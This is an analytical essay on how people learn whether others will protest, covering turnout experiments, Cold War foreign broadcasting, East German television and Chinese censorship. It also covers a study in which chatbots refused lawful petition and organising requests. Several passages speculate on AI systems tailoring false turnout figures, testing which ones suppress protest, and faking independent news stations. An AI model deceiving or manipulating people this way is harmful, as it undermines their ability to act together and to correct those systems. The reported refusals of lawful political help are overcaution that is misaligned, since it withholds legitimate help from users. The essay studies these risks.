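In the raw data, people who expected more others to attend were slightly more likely to go, the opposite of the experimental result. Perhaps keen protesters tend to know other keen protesters. A survey without the randomised message would therefore have suggested that people's decisions to protest are complements. The study also has weaknesses. Participants reported their attendance in December, nearly three months later, and were not paid for accurate guesses. Canen and Chakraborty point out that without such payments, nobody can tell whether a person is reporting the mean of her beliefs, the mode or something else.

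*Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, by Hager, Hensel and colleagues, found opposite effects among supporters of a right-leaning movement in Germany and of the left-leaning movement that opposed it. The study recruited 1,464 experienced activists, who had attended five protests on average, and showed them either a low or a high official estimate of turnout on each side. A higher estimate for their own side made right-leaning supporters less willing to take part and left-leaning supporters more willing. The estimate for the opposing side made no difference.

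Hager and colleagues think social motives are stronger on the left. They also found that most of the population approves of the left-leaning protests and scorns the right-leaning ones, so a left-leaning activist can expect more praise as her protest grows. Their experiment measured intentions to protest. In Hong Kong, 17 percent of students had planned to march and about 3 percent did, so a change in intentions may lead to a much smaller change in turnout.

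The turnout figures in these studies described people the participants mostly did not know. Friends seem to have a different effect. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend a protest, and varied how many students in the same subject and year received it. Students who went because of the incentive were more likely to protest again a year later, although their political beliefs did not change. In the version published in 2021, this happened only if enough of a student's social circle had also received the incentive.

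Non-randomised studies also find that participation spreads. Cantoni and colleagues cite research finding that Chilean students were more likely to protest when their peers did, and that the spread of an online social network in Russia raised protest turnout. *Protest without Romance* reports spillovers between participants in the United States. In these cases, people may have learned from one another where to meet or how bad the government was, as well as how many others would come. Friends' participation could therefore make people more likely to protest even if learning only that more people will come makes them less likely to.

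### Why the answers differ

Danger is one likely reason. Hong Kong's government tolerated the July march, so a small march was fairly safe, while a huge one might provoke the police. If a government attacks every protest, a larger crowd can't make a crackdown much more likely, but it can lower each protester's risk. Cantoni and colleagues expect that under those conditions people will be more likely to protest when they think others will, and they cite Eastern Europe before 1989 as an example. That would make the growing crowds in Leipzig consistent with the Hong Kong result, although Leipzig's protesters also saw the authorities become more tolerant from week to week.

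The stage a movement has reached may matter as well. A student who missed the march in 2016 could expect another in 2017, and the march was unlikely to bring down the government. By contrast, Cantoni and colleagues expect people to be more willing to join a one-shot protest that will either topple a regime or fail completely if they think others will join. They also say the effect could reverse within a single protest at a different level of turnout. A student who expects 3 percent of her classmates to march may think the protest is hopeless, but if she expects 40 percent, she may feel she isn't needed.

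This is a reasonable explanation of why the results differ, but the experiments did not test it. The Hong Kong and German turnout experiments took place where protest was legal or tolerated, and none of them varied how dangerous it was to protest. The comparison between friends and strangers also relies on separate studies with different designs.

### What a false count would do

In a threshold model, a government that wants to keep turnout low should hide how many people will protest. If people behave like the Hong Kong students, however, hiding the number would raise turnout, and the government could lower it by exaggerating the number instead. Organisers of the July marches have regularly claimed more marchers than independent observers estimated, while the police have claimed fewer. The organisers' high counts may impress the government after a march, but a high forecast beforehand could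 reduce turnout.

An AI system that could change how many protesters people expected would therefore have to know how its audience would react. The results from the German activists suggest that a single false figure could discourage one group and encourage another. To discourage both, a system able to tailor messages could tell right-leaning supporters to expect an enormous crowd and left-leaning supporters to expect almost nobody. It could also use the researchers' method to learn which figure worked on whom, by showing people different numbers at random and recording who protested.

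An uprising against AI systems that nobody could correct would probably be more like the one-shot, dangerous protests in which Cantoni and colleagues expect people to be more likely to join when they learn that others will. The systems would then do better to understate turnout, and people who wanted them gone would gain from making the real number visible. This extrapolates from the team's explanation of their result, and their experiment found the opposite effect.

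People who knew that the system controlled the figures would discount them. Edmond's model shows why this may not fully protect them, since they wouldn't know how much to subtract. *Global Manipulation by Local Obfuscation (2022)* studies a similar game in which the regime's defender can commit to any information policy. The defender's best policy is to tell some people the regime's true strength and give others a slightly higher figure. A public announcement works less well because everyone knows what everyone else has heard. When people privately receive different figures, each has to guess what the others believe, and the same uncertainty kept Carla and her friends at home. Neighbours who compared their screens would notice that the figures differed, but they still wouldn't know which one was true.

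## Foreign radio, West German television and samizdat: news from outside a state monopoly

Neighbours who compare their screens can find out that their news differs, but they need another source to learn which version is true. In the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, where communist governments ran the legal news media, people turned to foreign radio, West German television and samizdat (texts typed and passed on without permission). Researchers found little sign that West German television brought people out to protest, although many scholars and policymakers have credited Western broadcasts with helping to bring down the communist governments.

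### How the news got in

Shortwave signals bounce off the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, so a transmitter in Western Europe could reach listeners thousands of kilometres away. The United States paid for Radio Free Europe, aimed at Eastern Europe, and Radio Liberty, aimed at the Soviet Union. Both tried to sound like the domestic stations those countries would have had if free.

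Governments jammed the stations by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. This worked best in cities, where a nearby jammer could drown out a distant signal. Georgiev's dissertation on jamming describes how technical monitors at Radio Free Europe tracked its signal strength. In the 1950s the station also sent printed leaflets by weather balloon to make up for jammed frequencies. Moscow stopped jamming Radio Liberty in November 1988, and the share of people listening roughly doubled. That estimate is rough because the station could not survey anyone inside the Soviet Union for most of its history. Parta recounts in *Under the Radar* that it relied on travellers, émigrés and letter writers instead.

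The stations had their own biases. In *Freedom Over the Airwaves*, Semelin (2015) criticises Voice of America for condemning communist abuses while ignoring abuses in Chile and other countries that the US government favoured. He also writes bluntly about the CIA's role in Radio Liberty.

West German television reached East Germans without any special effort from abroad, because broadcasts meant for West German viewers crossed the border and viewers there spoke the same language. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, communist youth squads tore down hundreds of rooftop antennas that pointed west, but the campaign was so unpopular that the party soon dropped it. By the 1980s, between 85 and 90 percent of East Germans regularly watched West German television.

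People passed samizdat from hand to hand. The best-known Soviet example, the *Chronicle of Current Events*, reported arrests, trials and conditions in prison camps from 1968 until the early 1980s. Its first editor, the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya, typed several copies at once using carbon paper, and readers typed more. The fifth issue told readers to send news back along the same chain, by giving it to whoever had handed them the *Chronicle*, who would pass it back in the same way until it reached the editors. It warned them not to trace the chain themselves, because people would take them for informers. Most readers therefore knew only the people next to them in the chain and could not betray the rest.

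The editors wrote in a dry style, giving names, dates and the articles of the criminal code under which people were charged. They marked reports they could not confirm and printed corrections in later issues. A false report would have endangered the people in it and helped prosecutors who called the whole publication slander. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, still stopped the *Chronicle* for about a year and a half from late 1972, partly by threatening new arrests whenever an issue appeared.

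Foreign radio could carry a typescript's contents to millions of people, far more than the paper copies could reach. Sosin's *Sparks of Liberty*, an insider's history of Radio Liberty, recalls how the station broadcast the words of dissidents such as Andrei Sakharov and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. Television worked in a similar way in October 1989, when two East German activists filmed the Leipzig march from a church tower and a Western correspondent got the tape out. West German television broadcast it back to East Germany the next day. Much of the foreign stations' news about these countries came from people inside them.

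### The part of East Germany without Western television

The Dresden district, in the south-east, was too far from the Western transmitters and too hilly for most homes to receive West German television. Other East Germans called the area the "valley of the clueless". Who could watch depended largely on geography rather than political opinion, which gave researchers a natural experiment.

*Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a formerly secret survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from eight districts. An East German youth research institute conducted the survey between November 1988 and February 1989, when almost nobody expected the government to fall. In the Dresden district, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent elsewhere.

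Kern and Hainmueller compared districts rather than viewers and non-viewers, because people who disliked the government may have been keener to watch. In its simplest form, their method divides the difference in average support for the regime between Dresden and the other districts by the difference in the share of people watching. For example, if support was 0.13 points higher outside Dresden and viewing was 62 percentage points more common there, the estimated effect would be 0.13 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.21 points. The estimate applies to people who watched if they could get a signal and otherwise did not, about 62 percent of the sample.

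West German television made these people more supportive of the East German regime. Survey respondents said whether they believed in Marxism-Leninism, felt attached to East Germany and thought that the exercise of political power matched their own views. After adjusting for personal characteristics, Kern and Hainmueller estimated that watching raised support by 0.19 to 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

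The proposed explanation is that East Germans watched West German television mainly for entertainment. Access to it raised young people's satisfaction with their leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Western reports of crime and unemployment might also have put viewers off capitalism, but the evidence for that is weaker. Viewers felt slightly less attached to West Germany, but the difference could be due to chance.

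Applications to emigrate fit the same pattern. In 1988 the Dresden district had 16.4 new applications per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of about 7.5 across the eight districts. Within the district, counties with no reception averaged 6.0 a year between 1985 and 1988, while counties with at least partial reception averaged 2.8, though this comparison covers only 16 counties. Officials in the town of Weissenberg reported that residents had become "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials had a reason to exaggerate, because they wanted to keep an illegal satellite dish. But in August 1988, after receiving reports of this kind, the party leadership lifted almost all restrictions on private dishes.

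The method fails if people in Dresden disliked the regime more for some reason other than poor television reception. Kern and Hainmueller found that the district resembled the others on 24 social and economic measures, and had voted much like them in 1946, before television. They got similar results from a 1984 survey, including when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town that also had poor reception. Respondents put unmarked questionnaires into a sealed urn, which reduced their reason to hide their opinions, and any remaining fear would bias the comparison only if it differed between areas with and without reception. The main limits are that the respondents were young and that the survey ended months before the crisis of 1989. Television that kept people content in an ordinary year might still have helped them rebel once it showed marches.

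### Whether television spread the protests

Kern's *Foreign Media and Protest Diffusion in Authoritarian Regimes* (2011) tested whether West German television helped protest spread by matching counties without it to similar counties that had it. Protest spread no faster or further in the counties with reception. A separate survey of college students also found no sign that viewers were more likely to protest. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) pointed out that these findings are hard to reconcile with both Kuran's and Lohmann's theories, since West German television gave viewers exactly the information that people need according to those theories.

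Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern summarised a later, larger test in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They estimated reception in each county with a model of how signals travel over terrain, and counted 2,734 protest events between September 1989 and March 1990. They drew partly on police and Stasi records, which avoided a bias in newspaper counts, since these may miss protests that no journalist saw. After accounting for more than 20 other differences between counties, they found no detectable effect of reception on whether protests occurred. The result was the same when they looked separately at the weeks before the Wall fell, or only at each county's first protest.

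The radio evidence from the 1953 revolt is similar. Observers in East and West gave much of the credit or blame to RIAS, the American-run radio station in Berlin. Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff, in *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, compared towns with stronger and weaker RIAS signals and found no evidence that the broadcasts spread the protests. They think social ties probably mattered more, which agrees with what Leipzig residents said in 1990 about friends.

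These studies compare one place with another, so they would miss an effect that reached everywhere at once. A woman in Dresden who saw no pictures of the Leipzig march could hear about it from a cousin by telephone, or from Western radio. If such news travelled within days, counties with and without West German television would behave alike even though the news had first spread through television. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern allowed for protest spreading between neighbouring areas and for other sources of political information, but county data capture little of the news that people passed on by telephone.

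Dresden also complicates the comparison. In early October 1989, trains carrying East German refugees from Prague to the West passed through the city, and thousands of people clashed with police around the station, so residents could see the crisis without West German television. And if *Opium for the Masses* is right, years without Western entertainment had left more people there discontented. That would tend to raise protest in the counties without West German television, and could hide any increase that the news caused elsewhere.

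Grdešić, in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, followed events over time instead and did find a link: in the first phase of the revolution, protest increased when West German television covered protests more. But a growing movement attracts both cameras and new marchers, so the coverage may not have caused the growth. The introduction to a 1990 study by the journalist Buhl argues that Western news did not trigger the revolution, since East Germans had had access to it since the early 1970s without rising up, but that it sped the revolution up once it had begun. The county studies are evidence against even this view, unless the news reached people without West German television almost as fast.

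### Moscow, August 1991

The case for foreign radio looks stronger in Moscow. On 19 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials announced that President Mikhail Gorbachev was too ill to govern, and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, led the resistance from the Russian parliament building, the White House, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two Radio Liberty reporters were on the building's eleventh floor. Parta writes in *August 1991* that they telephoned reports to the station in Munich, and that Yeltsin's call for a general strike went out across the country within minutes. Elliot's *Report from Moscow* (1991) describes a politics professor who recorded the station's broadcast of Yeltsin's first decree against the coup and took it to the local council in Dubna.

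Surveys by local institutes found that the share of people who listened to Radio Liberty's Russian service during the coup ranged from 17 percent in Tallinn to 38 percent in Riga. These figures show that the station had a large audience, but not how many listeners would have stayed at home without it. The accounts by Parta and Elliot come from people who worked for the station. Listeners also had other sources, since the Moscow station Ekho Moskvy stayed on the air and Muscovites could see the tanks.

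The best causal evidence comes from the presidential election of June 1991, two months before the coup. Conditions in the ionosphere, which are unrelated to politics, made Radio Liberty easier to hear in some Russian districts than in others. The economist Garcia-Arenas compared these districts and found that Yeltsin did better and the communists did worse where reception was better. Voting is private and fairly safe, so a broadcast that changes someone's vote may not be enough to get her to stand in front of a tank. But the election did give Yeltsin the authority he used to call on people to resist.

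Moscow also differs from Leipzig in that the crowd came out against a coup rather than against the sitting ruler. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* (Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin 2021) models a ruler who faces both protests and coups. In the model, informed citizens may protest against the ruler, but they may also protest to restore him after a coup. So although Gorbachev had reason to regret free media in 1990, he had reason to welcome them during the coup of August 1991.

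### Silence and false news

When the 1991 coup began, Soviet state television showed *Swan Lake* instead of reporting it. *In 1991, Soviet Citizens Saw Swans On The TV* (Maynes, 2021) describes how viewers took the ballet as a sign of trouble. They had learned to interpret such changes because Soviet broadcasters had replaced normal programmes with solemn music when leaders died.

How much people can infer from silence depends on how much news they would otherwise expect. Suppose a serious government failure happens in one week out of five, and reporters uncover half of these failures. With a free press, 90 weeks in 100 are quiet, and in ten of those a failure went unreported, so a reader in a quiet week puts the chance of a failure at about 11 percent. If a censor blocks every report, all 100 weeks are quiet and the chance is 20 percent. A citizen who would revolt at anything above 15 percent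 therefore stays at home in most weeks under a free press, but is always ready to revolt under total censorship. A citizen who would revolt only above 25 percent never revolts under total censorship.

*State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) develops this logic into a fuller model. In the model, a ruler would do better by committing in advance to censor slightly less, because citizens would then find an absence of bad news more reassuring. The commitment is hard to keep because suppressing each damaging report seems worthwhile when it arrives. The model also assumes that citizens know roughly how often news is suppressed, which people who have never had a free press may misjudge.

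Outright falsehoods carry a different risk, because people with access to outside news can recognize them. In September 1989, as thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary, the party newspaper printed a story about a railway cook who said he had been drugged with a menthol cigarette in Budapest and taken to the West. Anyone with West German television could watch the refugees cheering. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes Less Is More*, matched 17,551 ratings of state media from weekly East German surveys to what West German news had reported and where people could receive it. Respondents with access to the Western version strongly disapproved of state news that censored or falsified events.

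The ratings measure what viewers thought of the news, so they are consistent with the finding that television did not increase protest. A viewer could despise the evening news, enjoy a Western crime series afterwards and still stay home from the Monday protests. But a state that loses its audience's trust loses a means of persuading people later, when it may need them to believe that a march has been cancelled or that nobody came.

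### Who counts as outside

An outside source also depends on whoever pays for it. In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that funds Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia. Voice of America put most of its staff on leave, then recalled some of its Persian-language journalists in June when Israel and Iran went to war. Radio Free Asia suspended news production at the end of October. But by 2026, according to CEPA, a think tank on European policy, Russian journalists in exile had built a well-developed network of outlets whose work mattered to millions of people.

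Persian-language channels in London reach Iranian homes by satellite, so the shutdown of Iran's internet in January 2026 did not by itself cut off their broadcasts. Iran has jammed the signals and bans satellite dishes, though many households own them anyway. During a shutdown, getting news out of Iran is harder for the channels than broadcasting into it, because they need people inside the country, as Radio Liberty needed its reporters in Moscow's White House.

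All these sources were outside because a border separated them from the government they reported on. If the same AI systems shaped information on both sides, a foreign station would offer no independent check. The systems could even imitate an independent station convincingly, using an exiled journalist's voice, and make it agree with the domestic news. They also wouldn't have to leave a gap in the news, as the broadcasts of *Swan Lake* did, because they could fill it with an ordinary-looking bulletin. And if *Opium for the Masses* is a guide, good entertainment might do more to keep people quiet than the fake station or the bulletin.

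News from outside would still include what people saw for themselves and what they heard from others they knew and could question in person. The East German ratings suggest that lies about local events would be the riskiest to tell, since many people could check them, and that a lie about a distant city would be safer to tell. To check a lie about a distant city, people would need something like the *Chronicle*'s chain of acquaintances, carrying paper from town to town. One forger could still corrupt the chain, and it would be slow. In its early years the *Chronicle* came out about every two months, and less time than that passed between the first Leipzig march around the ring road and the fall of the Wall.

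## China: censorship of organizing rather than criticism, and its traces in chatbots

By 2011 people in China could publish to strangers within minutes, whereas readers of the *Chronicle* had often waited two months for an issue. They posted on nearly 1,400 social media sites, and many attacked the government. Censors left up a blogger's post saying that the officials of Yulin, a northern city, all kept mistresses and that the city government had no humanity. But in the same months they deleted local posts supporting Chen Fei, an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported.

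*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) uses cases like these to compare two theories. In the first, censors remove criticism so that what remains makes the government look good. In the second, they remove posts with collective-action potential, meaning posts that could bring people together to act, whatever opinion they express. If the second theory is right, people can learn that others share their grievance without learning that anyone is ready to act on it.

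### Copies made before the deletions

Chinese censors reviewed posts manually and usually took up to a day to delete them, so an automated system could copy the posts first. The researchers' programs downloaded posts from 1,382 sites in the first half of 2011 and checked repeatedly for deletions. A deleted post left a notice, which distinguished it from a broken link. The team collected 3.7 million posts on 85 topics chosen in advance, ranging from a video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and analysed a random sample of 127,283.

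Censors removed about 13 percent of all posts. A topic's sensitivity was a poor guide to what they would delete, since they removed 24 percent of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive and 16 or 17 percent on the rest. The event that people were discussing mattered much more. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of posts and traced each to an event, such as a riot or a rise in electricity prices. They then compared the share of posts removed during each burst with the share removed on the same topic at other times. The share removed during bursts was higher by an average of 27 percentage points for events with collective-action potential, but lower by an average of 1 point for government policies and 4 points for other news. Censors removed a large share of pornography and of criticism of the censors at all times, not just during bursts.

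Whether a post criticised or supported the state made no measurable difference to its chance of being removed. Censors removed about 80 percent of critical and supportive posts alike about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolitions. They removed about 10 percent of both kinds of post about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices.

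But the team defined collective-action potential broadly. The definition covered protests and crowds, and also events involving anyone who had organised protests before, so posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest counted even if they proposed no gathering. Some of those deletions could equally be described as an attempt to silence a famous critic. The programs also missed posts that sites blocked before publication and posts that people didn't write because they feared arrest.

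### Why censors deleted praise

One of the deleted posts about Fuzhou condemned the bomber and praised the compensation that the government paid for demolished homes. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, shoppers in Zhejiang province rushed to buy salt because of a rumour that its iodine protected people from radiation. Posts about the salt were heavily censored, especially on local sites, even though the subject had nothing to do with politics.

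King and colleagues give a practical reason for this. Censors would struggle to agree on whether a particular post might start a protest, but they can easily agree on whether it concerns one. Once somebody has decided that an event is dangerous, censors can routinely remove posts about it. The approach also fits Kuran's and Lohmann's accounts of crowds, because people who read a post condemning a crowd still learn that the crowd exists. King and colleagues think the government objects to anyone else being able to mobilize large numbers of people, for any purpose.

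Criticism, by contrast, can help the leaders in Beijing see which local officials people hate and replace those officials before anger builds up.

### Posts written for the censors to find

The posts from 2011 left open the possibility that supportive and critical posts differed in some way the researchers hadn't noticed. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, dealt with this by writing posts themselves. Between April and July 2013 the team used accounts on 100 sites, including 97 blogging sites that carried 87 percent of the country's blog posts, and submitted 1,200 posts, no two the same. Some supported the government and others criticised it. Some concerned policies in the news, and others concerned four events with collective-action potential:

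- the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had burned herself to death in protest;
- a dispute over land for a golf course, in which villagers seized the local party secretary;
- a clash in Xinjiang that killed 24 people;
- the release of an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment.

Chance decided which posts went to which account.

Writing about one of these events instead of a policy raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. Taking the government's side had no consistent effect. Across 12 topics, six estimates of the difference between supportive and critical posts were above zero and six were below, nearly all of them small enough to be due to chance. King and colleagues also tested the limits of the theory with a smaller set of posts, and conclude that censors will remove even a post about a rally in favour of a popular leader.

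The experiment also covered review before publication, which the earlier study had missed. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held some posts for review, apparently by matching keywords. They held 40 percent of the team's posts, and 63 percent of those never appeared. But the filters were bad at finding posts about protests. If anything, they stopped supportive posts slightly more often than critical ones, since both sides use the same words. Correcting the filters' mistakes took a great many human censors. When the team set up a small site to learn how the software worked, the supplier recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From this, King and colleagues estimated in a draft of the article that private companies alone employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

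### Friction and flooding

Margaret Roberts, one of the three researchers, later argued in her book *Censored* (2018) that censorship can work without frightening people or hiding anything completely. One method, friction, makes information slower or harder to reach. Determined people still get it, but most give up, often without knowing they have missed anything. A feed that ranks a post too low for most people to see has a similar effect. Another method, flooding, buries the information under other material.

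Friction could matter a great deal to an uprising. Those who take the trouble to get around it mostly oppose the government already. In Lohmann's account of Leipzig, other people learned most from marchers with no record of opposition. In China, such people are the most likely to give up looking for censored information.

The best evidence on flooding comes from the leaked emails of the propaganda office in Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China, which a blogger published in December 2014. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, extracted 43,757 posts written on the government's behalf from the emails. About 80 percent were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, expressions of gratitude and tributes to revolutionary heroes. In a random sample of 200, none argued with a critic or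 taunted a foreign country, although journalists and academics had long believed that the government hired people to argue with its critics online, at a rumoured 50 cents (half a yuan) a post. More than 200 government offices had produced nearly all of the posts, and the researchers found no sign that the writers got any extra pay.

The team then looked for similar accounts in 100 other counties, choosing those that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had no more than ten followers. Cheerleading made up 64 percent of their posts. To check these accounts, the researchers asked the owners, in flattering terms, whether they had experience of guiding public opinion online. Of those who answered, 59 percent said yes, compared with 57 percent of the commentators named in the leak and 19 percent of ordinary users.

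King and colleagues estimate that the government posted 448 million of these comments in 2013. The figure depends on a long chain of assumptions. It extrapolates from the leaked posts to all of Zhanggong, then to Jiangxi province and then to the country, assuming that officials everywhere write roughly the same number of posts per internet user. The calculation also uses about 20 million internet users for Jiangxi in one step and 14.7 million in the next. Using 20 million in both would lower the national total to about 328 million. Either total would be well under 1 percent of everything that people in China posted.

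Timing therefore matters more than volume. After the deadly clash in Xinjiang in 2013, the Zhanggong office sent out an email about it at 5:30 pm. By 8 pm it was reporting hundreds of new posts on topics such as the local economy and the "China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping. Another 3,500 posts followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in 2014. This looks like an attempt to change the subject, though the researchers could not measure whether it worked.

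### Arrests before the anniversary

The largest burst in the leaked emails, more than 18,000 posts about veterans and martyrs, came at Qingming in April, when families tend graves. The posts may have been meant to distract people from protesting, since Qingming has long been a focal point for protest and some people use it to remember those the army killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. But a government might also praise dead heroes on such a day without wanting to distract anyone.

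Deleting posts does little to stop people from using a well-known date to coordinate protests, but the police know the date too. In *Focal Points, Dissident Calendars, and Preemptive Repression* (2019), the political scientist Rory Truex found that the Chinese authorities detain more dissidents around anniversaries and political meetings. In Granovetter's square, this would mean removing the person who would break the first window, without changing the other 99 people or needing to know what they think.

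This works only if the police also know who is likely to act first. The Stasi would have had no reason to arrest the Leipzig onlookers who joined the march of 25 September.

### Did the government choose to allow criticism?

Other researchers accept that Chinese censors concentrate on protest but doubt that the government tolerates criticism as freely as these studies suggest. Dimitar Gueorguiev and Edmund Malesky argue in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (2019) that officials had invited public comment on some of the policies that people were criticising. Censors would naturally leave up criticism the government had asked for, but might treat uninvited criticism differently.

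The 2014 experiment doesn't fully answer this objection. It compared supportive and critical posts on the same policy, so if officials had asked for comments on that policy, censors would have spared both. Some posts that survived in 2011 were certainly uninvited, including the attack on Yulin and one that blamed the party for abandoning political reform after Tiananmen. King and colleagues say they have thousands more like these, but such examples can't show how many similar posts the censors removed.

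In *The Limits of Commercialized Censorship in China*, Blake Miller used leaked records from Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and found that the company sometimes disobeyed the government's instructions, partly because it didn't want to censor more strictly than a competitor. A post may therefore have stayed up only because the company wanted to keep its users. This makes the evidence about what the government tolerates weaker than the evidence about what censors delete.

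The deletions did not stop protest from spreading. A Chinese sociologist whom King and colleagues cite counted 180,000 "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots, in 2010. In *Social Media and Collective Action in China* (2024), Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu studied billions of Sina Weibo posts and found that protests and strikes spread between cities whose users often reposted one another, even though hardly any posts openly helped to organise them. Apparently people could learn that others were protesting from posts that did not call for action. This gives censors a reason to delete every post about an event, but enough posts survived for protests to spread.

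### Blank paper

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Parts of the city had been locked down for more than three months under the government's attempt to stamp out Covid-19. Many people believed the restrictions had kept residents from escaping, which officials denied. Within days people held vigils and protests in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on many university campuses. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper.

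Censors targeted posts about the gatherings, as collective-action theory predicts. But people copied and reposted videos faster than the censors could remove them, even though Apple had that month restricted AirDrop in China, which sends files directly between nearby phones. The protesters also needed less information than usual. Almost everyone in the country had lived under the same restrictions, so people already knew that others shared the grievance. In Shanghai, people gathered on a street named after Urumqi, an obvious place to mourn the dead. A blank sheet contained no keyword for a filter to catch, and anyone in China could guess what it meant.

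Friction, flooding and deletion did not prevent protests in many cities at once when a single shocking event followed years of shared hardship. Policing was more effective. Officers filled the meeting places, checked phones and questioned people who had attended, and most of the street protests ended within days. On 7 December the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions. The protests may have hastened that decision, but their effect is hard to isolate because the virus was already spreading beyond control and the restrictions were damaging the economy.

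### Asking a chatbot to help with a petition

Someone organising a petition may now ask a chatbot to draft it. The company behind the chatbot then decides whether she gets that help, before any social media company decides whether the finished text can stay up. Chinese rules from 2023 require chatbot providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbot refusals show the same distinction between criticism and organising that censors make.

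They tested ten language models, the systems behind chatbots. Four came from US companies (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and four from Chinese ones (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6). The other two, one from each country, were smaller models that anyone can download.

Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese models refuse political requests more than American ones do. Because some models refuse more requests of every kind, they compared 58 political requests with 58 non-political requests of similar harmfulness. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. With only eight models, though, this difference could easily be chance. Of the 70 ways to label four of the eight models "Chinese", 17 give a difference at least that large (p = 0.243). Leaving out the two most permissive American models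 makes the difference disappear.

A second experiment gave much clearer results because it compared each model's answers to nearly identical requests. It used 216 political requests on 18 topics, all for lawful and peaceful activities. Each request was for help with either expressing an opinion or organising other people, either supported or opposed the government, and was set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Only the names of the cities and the government changed between settings. Twelve further requests without political content served as controls.

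The four Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China, 24 percent of those set in the foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those set in the fictional place. Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan when asked for help with a petition in a Canadian city, but refused and pointed to official channels when the same request named Chinese cities.

Organising also made a large difference. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over the three settings:

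| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| For the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

The models refused to help organise peaceful support for the government more often than they refused to help criticise it. On average, organising raised refusals by 27 percentage points, and opposition to the government raised them by 15. Organising raised refusals by only 8 points among the non-political controls, so group planning alone does not explain the larger increase.

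The models only partly match the human censors. In the studies by King and colleagues, taking the government's side made no difference to censorship, but it did affect the models' responses. The models also refused about 42 percent of requests for help with criticism that involved no organising, while censors had removed only about 10 percent of critical posts on policy topics. These percentages measure different things, but it is plausible that the models would be stricter. A company that fears punishment for helping too much has little reason to preserve criticism for the benefit of officials in Beijing.

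The models could distinguish criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them in Chinese to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four correctly labelled 95.2 percent of the purely critical ones as not mobilising anyone. Doubao declined to classify some of the requests about organising in China. In 2013, King and colleagues thought that no machine could match the accuracy of China's human censors. Models that can sort requests this well could probably take over much of that work, although real posts are messier than requests written for an experiment.

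Chinese law may have contributed to the refusals, but so may the training data and the companies' general safety policies, and the experiment can't separate their effects. The American models showed a much weaker form of the same pattern. They refused 22.9 percent of requests that mentioned China and almost none of the others. They also refused 15 percent of requests to organise, compared with 0.5 percent of requests to express an opinion.

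### Why refusals are hard to count

King and colleagues could count deletions because posts are public until somebody removes them, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. Researchers can send their own requests, as Liu and colleagues did, but they can't see what other users asked or how often they got no help. Answers can also change with the wording, so researchers have no fixed set of requests to check.

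Models can withhold help without openly refusing. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the effect of organising was almost the same, at 29 points. But 23 percent of the answers to political requests were deflections, such as directing the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, compared with 2 percent in English. Partly for this reason, the difference in open refusals between requests about China and requests about a foreign country was about 20 points in Chinese, down from about 62 in English. Counting only open refusals would miss much of what the models withheld from users writing in Chinese, who are the most likely to ask about China.

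The same privacy limits what users can learn from one another. When posts about an event vanish from a busy forum, many readers notice, and each can guess that others have noticed too. If a chatbot refuses to help a thousand people in one city organise a vigil, each of them knows only about her own refusal. She loses little more than time, because she can still write the notice herself and pin it to a wall. A refusal would hinder her more if the same system also delivered her messages and decided who saw them.

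## Egypt in 2011 and Iran in 2026: cutting the internet during an uprising

A government that controls a country's internet cables can block all messages instead of choosing which ones to delete. Egypt's government disconnected almost every internet provider just after midnight on 28 January 2011, three days into protests against President Hosni Mubarak. Mobile phones stopped working in most areas that morning. The protests grew that day, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later. Iran's government imposed a more thorough internet shutdown on 8 January 2026, during the country's largest protests in several years. Those protests had largely stopped by the middle of the month.

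### How the cut may have spread protest in Cairo

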